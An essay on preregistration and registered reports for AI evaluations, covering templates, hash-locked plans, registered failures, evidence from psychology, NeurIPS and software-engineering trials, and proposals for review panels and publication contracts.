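### Templates and locked files

Vaccaro's template for experiments on how AI models behave requires far more detail than a typical psychology preregistration. Researchers give the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the settings, and the rules for retries and refusals. If another AI model will score the results, they also specify that model and its prompt. Researchers who plan to test several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards, which would prevent the selective reporting that Vaccaro's 2,430 set-ups made possible.

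The template also makes researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. A reader who learns that the registered prompt was the best of fifteen will trust the result less. Researchers can still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement that colleagues or saved logs could expose.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers AI evaluations more generally, from red-teaming a language model to choosing between two face recognition systems. Its protocol has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. The evaluator preregisters at the end of the third phase and explains any changes at the end of the sixth. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, which may not have an established way of testing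 AI.

PREP-Eval and Vaccaro differ on when to run pilot tests. PREP-Eval puts them after preregistration and asks evaluators to document any resulting changes, so readers can see what the pilot altered. Vaccaro lets researchers run pilots first if they disclose them, which makes researchers less likely to register a plan that can't work.

Some researchers also use software to lock the plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could work out the laws of imaginary worlds. Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in one file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An automatic check compares the file with its hash whenever someone saves a change to the project. To correct a mistake in the plan, Zhang publishes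 a new version, leaves the old file unchanged, and flags the change in any results that use the new version.

Locking a preregistration file makes later edits easy to detect, but it doesn't show what the researcher tried before creating the file. The date is also only as trustworthy as whoever recorded it. Researchers can set the dates in their own version histories, so a copy in a public registry is stronger evidence of when the file was written.

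### A registered failure and a recorded deviation

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether one AI model could tell from another's unfinished work on an arithmetic problem whether the answer would be right. They first had to show that the observing model gave stable readings, and they set the passing thresholds in advance. One threshold required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the model's rankings of candidate solutions when the same requests were repeated, but the correlation was only 0.40.

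A redesigned version had to give exactly the same ranking of ten candidates for at least 99 of 100 identical requests repeated the next day, but it did so for 78. Zhu and Zhang reported both failures and did not go on to investigate their original question.

They could easily have made the second result look better if the plan had let them choose the measure afterwards. The model's top choice was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates stayed in the same order, so they could have called the model "almost perfectly stable".

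But the plan had also set standards that the observer had little chance of meeting. In about 84% of the original tasks, the four candidate solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was often nothing meaningful to rank. Zhu and Zhang calculate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have shown that both standards were out of reach, which is a good reason to run a pilot first.

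In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) predicted that telling a model to try to refute its own code, in the manner of the philosopher Karl Popper, would raise its score by five points. The stronger of the two models he tested already scored 95.1% without the instruction, so it could gain at most 4.9 points.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) labelled all the results of one preregistered study descriptive rather than confirmatory because they had deviated from their plan. It was the fourth of four preregistered studies of software that automatically searches for better prompts and settings. In it, they varied how often each answer was correct in the examples used for the search. In all four comparisons, searches on lopsided examples seemed to produce set-ups that were worse at recognising the rarer answer. But the plan required Xu and Chen to publish certain hashes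 before making the first replication request, and they had not done so. They noted this after they knew the results.

The missing hashes were a clerical slip and probably didn't change any result, but without them outsiders would have had to rely on the researchers' word, which the hashes were meant to prevent. Xu and Chen also acknowledge that the next-model protocol sets a stronger standard than their own, because their plan fixed the rules but couldn't prevent tuning to particular models.

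### Objections

One objection to preregistration is that it discourages exploration, and people have discovered many surprising things about AI models by playing with them. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory. Surprises are also much easier to follow up than in medicine, because someone who notices an odd pattern could write a plan to test it and often have a new model to test within two weeks.

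The objection is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, where testers should keep looking for better ways to bring out a model's best performance. A plan for these tests could leave the prompts open but fix how much effort the testers will make, when they will stop, and what score would count as a warning.

Many preregistration plans in psychology were too vague to restrain anyone. An AI evaluation is easier to specify because most of it consists of text and code that researchers can publish in full. Criteria in ordinary language still leave some room for interpretation. For example, Zhang's scoring depends on whether a model's proposed rules explain a set of observations. He has two AI judges decide separately, and a person reviews their disagreements if they differ on more than 25% of the answers, a limit he also set in advance.

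Maziarz objects that preregistration doesn't change what researchers gain from a striking result. He is largely right, and the journals that rejected Goldacre's letters had little reason to care either. Some evidence suggests that preregistration benefits researchers. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered papers appeared in more prominent journals and attracted slightly more citations, but that may be because careful or ambitious researchers are more likely to preregister.

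An AI company has even less to gain from a plan that might force it to publish a poor score. But other people can change these incentives. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask why a study had no preregistration, and funders to consider requiring one. Large customers and regulators could make similar demands of companies, though they would also need to pay someone to compare the reports with the plans.

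Preregistration is useful even when the test questions are hidden. AI researchers often keep some questions aside so that nobody can tune a model to them. This protects well against memorised answers, but the tester can still choose the settings and the scoring after seeing the results. In Parupudi's study, such choices were enough to change which model came first.

Hidden questions also can't show whether the comparison was worth making. In Xu and Chen's second study, automatic searches raised a model's score by 34 points on questions the searches had not used. The improved versions scored 54.0% and 54.5%, but giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. Xu and Chen's plan for their next study included a comparison with that constant answer.

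Preregistration adds little when the tester has few choices to make, such as when an outside laboratory tests a model once on hidden questions, with the same settings it uses for every model.

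## Registered reports: review before the results exist

A preregistered plan can have serious flaws because nobody has to review it before the study begins. Researchers who follow a good plan may still struggle to publish a null result. Registered reports address both problems by having a journal review the plan and decide whether to publish the study before anyone has seen results. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, according to *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023), though the idea of reviewing study plans is older.

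### The two stages

In stage 1, the researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, sometimes with pilot data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the plan could answer it, and they can ask for changes. If they approve the plan, the journal gives it "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

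In stage 2, the researchers run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether they kept to the plan, explained any changes and drew conclusions that the evidence supports. As Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, reviewers can no longer challenge the hypotheses or methods, and editors can't reject the paper because of its results. Researchers can still add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

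Early review could have helped some of the preregistered AI studies that had problems. İşcan predicted a bigger gain than the model's starting score allowed, and a reviewer who asked for that score would probably have noticed. A reviewer could have asked Zhu and Zhang for a small pilot, which would have shown that the standards they set could not be met.

Some venues also require checks that don't depend on the study's result. The *Call for Registrations* (2026) from ICSME, a software engineering conference, asks for "outcome-neutral tests", including positive controls. In an AI evaluation, a positive control could be a set of known correct solutions. If the harness marks some of them wrong, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

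### Evidence from psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

With 71 papers, the margin of error on the 44% is about 12 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. But the two groups of researchers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and no bias, the share of positive results is:

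P(positive) = t · power + (1 − t) · 0.05

If power is 90%, a 44% rate of positive results in registered reports would mean that about 46% of their hypotheses are true. A higher share of true hypotheses cannot fully explain the 96% rate in ordinary papers, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would detect the effect. Selective publication or flexible analysis therefore probably explains at least part of the ordinary papers' high rate.

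How much of the 52-point gap bias explains depends on how safe the ordinary papers' hypotheses were. If 80% of them were true, unbiased research would have given 73% positive results. Safer hypotheses would then account for 29 points of the gap, and bias for the other 23. If the ordinary papers and registered reports tested equally risky hypotheses, bias would account for all 52 points. The comparison can't distinguish between these cases because nobody knows how many of the hypotheses were true.

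Researchers may well choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, since they know a null result won't stop publication. They also often use the format to repeat studies whose findings they doubt. However, replications explain little of the gap, because leaving out direct replications raised the registered reports' share of positive results only to 50%, according to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*. The remaining original studies may still have tested riskier hypotheses.

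*Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (Soderberg and colleagues, 2021) is a second comparison, this time of quality. In the study, 353 researchers each rated a pair of papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, and the difference in ratings could range from −4 to +4. Registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, by 0.46 points on average. The advantage was about one point for the rigour of the methods and analysis, and 0.66 for overall quality. The differences in novelty and creativity were small enough to be due to chance, which is mild evidence against the concern that early review favours dull studies.

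These ratings measure reviewers' opinions of the papers, and nobody checked whether the findings were more likely to hold up. Some reviewers may have recognised the format and approved of it. Careful researchers may also be more likely to choose it, as with ordinary preregistration.

### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine-learning researchers tried the format at two workshops of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The organisers called it preregistration, but Hofman and colleagues point out that these were registered reports, since reviewers accepted each proposal before the experiments. In *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020), the organisers argued that pressure to beat the best existing score leads researchers to leave out failures, which other groups then waste time repeating.

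The first workshop, in December 2020, led to 23 completed papers, published in the proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. One of the eight contributed talks has no matching paper there, so at least one project seems to have dropped out.

In *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, took requests for a repeat as a sign of "strong community interest". The second workshop was much smaller. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, and dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three completed papers. Researchers submitted proposals in September 2021, heard back in October and had until early May 2022 to submit their results. Second-stage reviewers were meant to check only that the researchers had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments.

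A journal's promise to publish a null result doesn't ensure that anyone will write it up. Some of the researchers behind the seven missing papers may have run out of time or published elsewhere. But if disappointing results put some of them off, the workshop lost findings it was meant to preserve.

One of the three completed papers was a benchmark study, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022). Its aim was to measure how well current algorithms control a system that keeps changing while they compute their next action. So registered reports can work for studies that mainly aim to measure performance.

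### Software engineering

Software engineering has kept the format going for longer. Since 2020, three conferences have reviewed plans at stage 1, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* has handled the finished papers. Ernst and Baldassarre, who helped run the scheme, published figures up to late 2022 but warn that the figures may be incomplete.

| Year of plan | Plans submitted | Accepted in principle | Results submitted | Papers published |
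|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2021 | Not fully recorded | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 27 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The 2020 plans are the fairest test because researchers had had about two years to complete them. Half of those accepted had become published papers, despite the pandemic. The 2022 figures are low mostly because those plans were recent.

Twenty-five authors and reviewers responded to a survey after the first conference, and all said they would submit to such a track again. Eighteen were comfortable with early acceptance leading to a paper in a leading journal, and six were uncomfortable. One reviewer disliked having "this burden on my shoulders" so early. Most thought four pages was too short for a proper plan, and the 2026 ICSME track allows six.

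The organisers also found the scheme hard to administer. Papers moved between conferences, journals and separate software systems, and when a reviewer left between stages, the replacement often started over. Ernst and Baldassarre give conflicting accounts of stage 2. They describe the usual first decision as a request for minor revisions, but write elsewhere that papers have "nearly always had major revisions". If the second account is right, early acceptance gave authors less certainty than the format is meant to provide.

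Studies that apply machine learning to software data were especially hard to review in advance, because researchers usually try several algorithms and rarely predict which will perform best. The conferences therefore introduced a weaker "continuity acceptance", which approves the starting plan but leaves the finished paper open to a full review. Under ICSME's 2026 rules, only confirmatory studies can receive in-principle acceptance. The rules give a new generative AI method for finding security flaws as an example of work that doesn't qualify. Null results are welcome, but a paper has to offer more than "we tried and failed".

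### How well the format fits AI evaluation

AI evaluations often measure how well a model performs without testing a hypothesis. This makes them look exploratory under ICSME's rules, but reviewers can still judge the measurement procedure before knowing the result. Vaccaro similarly argues that preregistration can fix a metric and a decision threshold just as well as it can fix a significance test. In 2026, Vaccaro was still urging conferences to consider special tracks for preregistered AI experiments.

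Delay is a bigger problem. ICSME's timetable allowed 39 days from submission to a stage 1 decision, which is quick for peer review. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the median wait for a new language model was about ten days. A plan that names one model could be out of date before the reviewers approve it, so plans should define which models are eligible, as the next-model protocol does. But a company deciding whether to release a particular model next week can't wait 39 days to start testing.

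Registered reports also give companies little incentive to use them. In-principle acceptance guarantees academics the publication they want even if the result is null, but a company can publish a score on its own website whenever it likes. A poor score drives away customers wherever it appears, so guaranteed publication is a risk to a company that could otherwise report only its better results.

A confidential test, such as one that covers biological weapons or depends on questions developers mustn't see, needs a different kind of review because its full plan can't be made public. Ernst and Baldassarre support keeping some accepted plans private until the study is finished. This protects the questions until then, but doesn't help if the tester wants to reuse them. A laboratory could publish the procedure and scoring rules, and let a few vetted reviewers inspect a random sample of the questions.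 Readers would then have to trust those reviewers on whether the questions measure what the laboratory claims.

### Reviewing one protocol for many models

Reviewers could approve a procedure once and let testers apply it to each new model. The closest detailed proposal comes from software engineering. In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci and Mbaka (2026) want the field's largest conference to replace its ordinary papers with two kinds. A "registered proposal" would contain the idea and a reviewed plan for testing it. From the following year, anyone could run the plan and submit a short "results report" that refers to the proposal for its methods.

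In an ordinary registered report, only the original authors are promised publication. Opening the plan to everyone would build in replication, and Massacci and Mbaka would bet that most ideas will fail when someone other than their inventor tests them. They also want conference chairs to remove any reviewer who tries to change an approved plan at the results stage. Their evidence is comments from a survey of software engineers, which show that some researchers are unhappy with the present system but not that the new one would work.

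For AI, the approved protocol would cover the harness, the scoring, how tasks are drawn and which models are eligible. If the test takes three days to run, the result could appear three days after a model's release. Reviewing a new plan first, on ICSME's timetable, would delay the result until six weeks after release.

Some journals already accept a series of studies under a registration that authors keep updating. PLOS says *PLOS ONE*'s format is less suited to this because the journal publishes the protocol and the final report separately. After the first follow-up, authors can submit further rounds there as ordinary research articles.

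A reusable protocol will need updating when its tasks saturate or its harness fails on a new model. The reviewers could approve rules for some adjustments in advance. Vaccaro's template allows such rules, such as switching to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Any change the rules don't cover would go back to the reviewers and get a new version number.

Massacci and Mbaka's ban on changing the plan would be a mistake for tests of dangerous abilities, because a better way of prompting the model may reveal a risk that the approved method missed. The tester could run both the approved method and the stronger attempt, and report the two results together.

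Letting anyone run the protocol also brings back selective reporting unless each team registers its run before starting. If five teams test a prompt that makes no difference, and only the one that finds an effect by chance writes a report, readers will see a reviewed method and a positive result but won't know about the other four teams.

### Review by an evaluation institute

Hofman and colleagues consider registered reports harder to run than preregistration because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for every plan. An institute that specialises in testing AI could keep a paid panel of reviewers. ICSME's reviewers, mostly volunteers with other jobs, had three weeks to write their first comments. A paid panel that already knew the protocol and had to check only a few changes might finish its first comments in two or three days.

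The panel would need to be separate from the people running the test. Otherwise, an institute would be approving its own designs, and staff might hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan a week before a launch. The panel would also need to be independent of the developer, which may control access to the model. Publishing the panel's comments with the result would let readers see whether the reviewers raised a serious problem and what the testers did about it.

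Fast reviewers will miss problems that slower ones would catch. This matters more for a new test of an unfamiliar danger than for a protocol that has already been fully reviewed and used several times. For a new test, an institute could label the first results provisional and finish the full review before using the test again.

### Contracts that require publication

When a journal accepts a study plan in principle, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, but the researchers can still abandon it. The *Journal of Development Economics* began a trial of this arrangement in March 2018, as Foster, Karlan and colleagues describe in *Pre-Results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*. An AI developer with a bad result would have a strong incentive to withdraw, so the developer must also be bound to publish.

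A contract between the developer and an outside laboratory could give the laboratory the right to publish the result by a fixed date, perhaps 30 days after the run. They would sign it before the first test question. The contract would need to cover runs that crash or that the developer stops halfway. It would also need to cover models that the developer cancels, and might let the laboratory publish those scores without the model's name.

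The developer should have time to point out errors and publish a reply, but no veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report. A contract could limit redactions to listed security reasons and let a third party decide whether a passage qualifies. Even when the details are too dangerous to publish, the laboratory could usually report that the test took place and whether the model crossed the agreed threshold.

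A developer could get around such a contract by rehearsing the test privately and signing only when it expects to do well. Keeping the questions secret makes rehearsal harder, but a developer can usually build a similar test. Customers have more power to prevent this than journals do. A hospital choosing an AI system could require every bidder to take the same reviewed test and let the laboratory publish all the scores. Developers that expected a poor score could still decline to bid, but the hospital would know which ones had declined.
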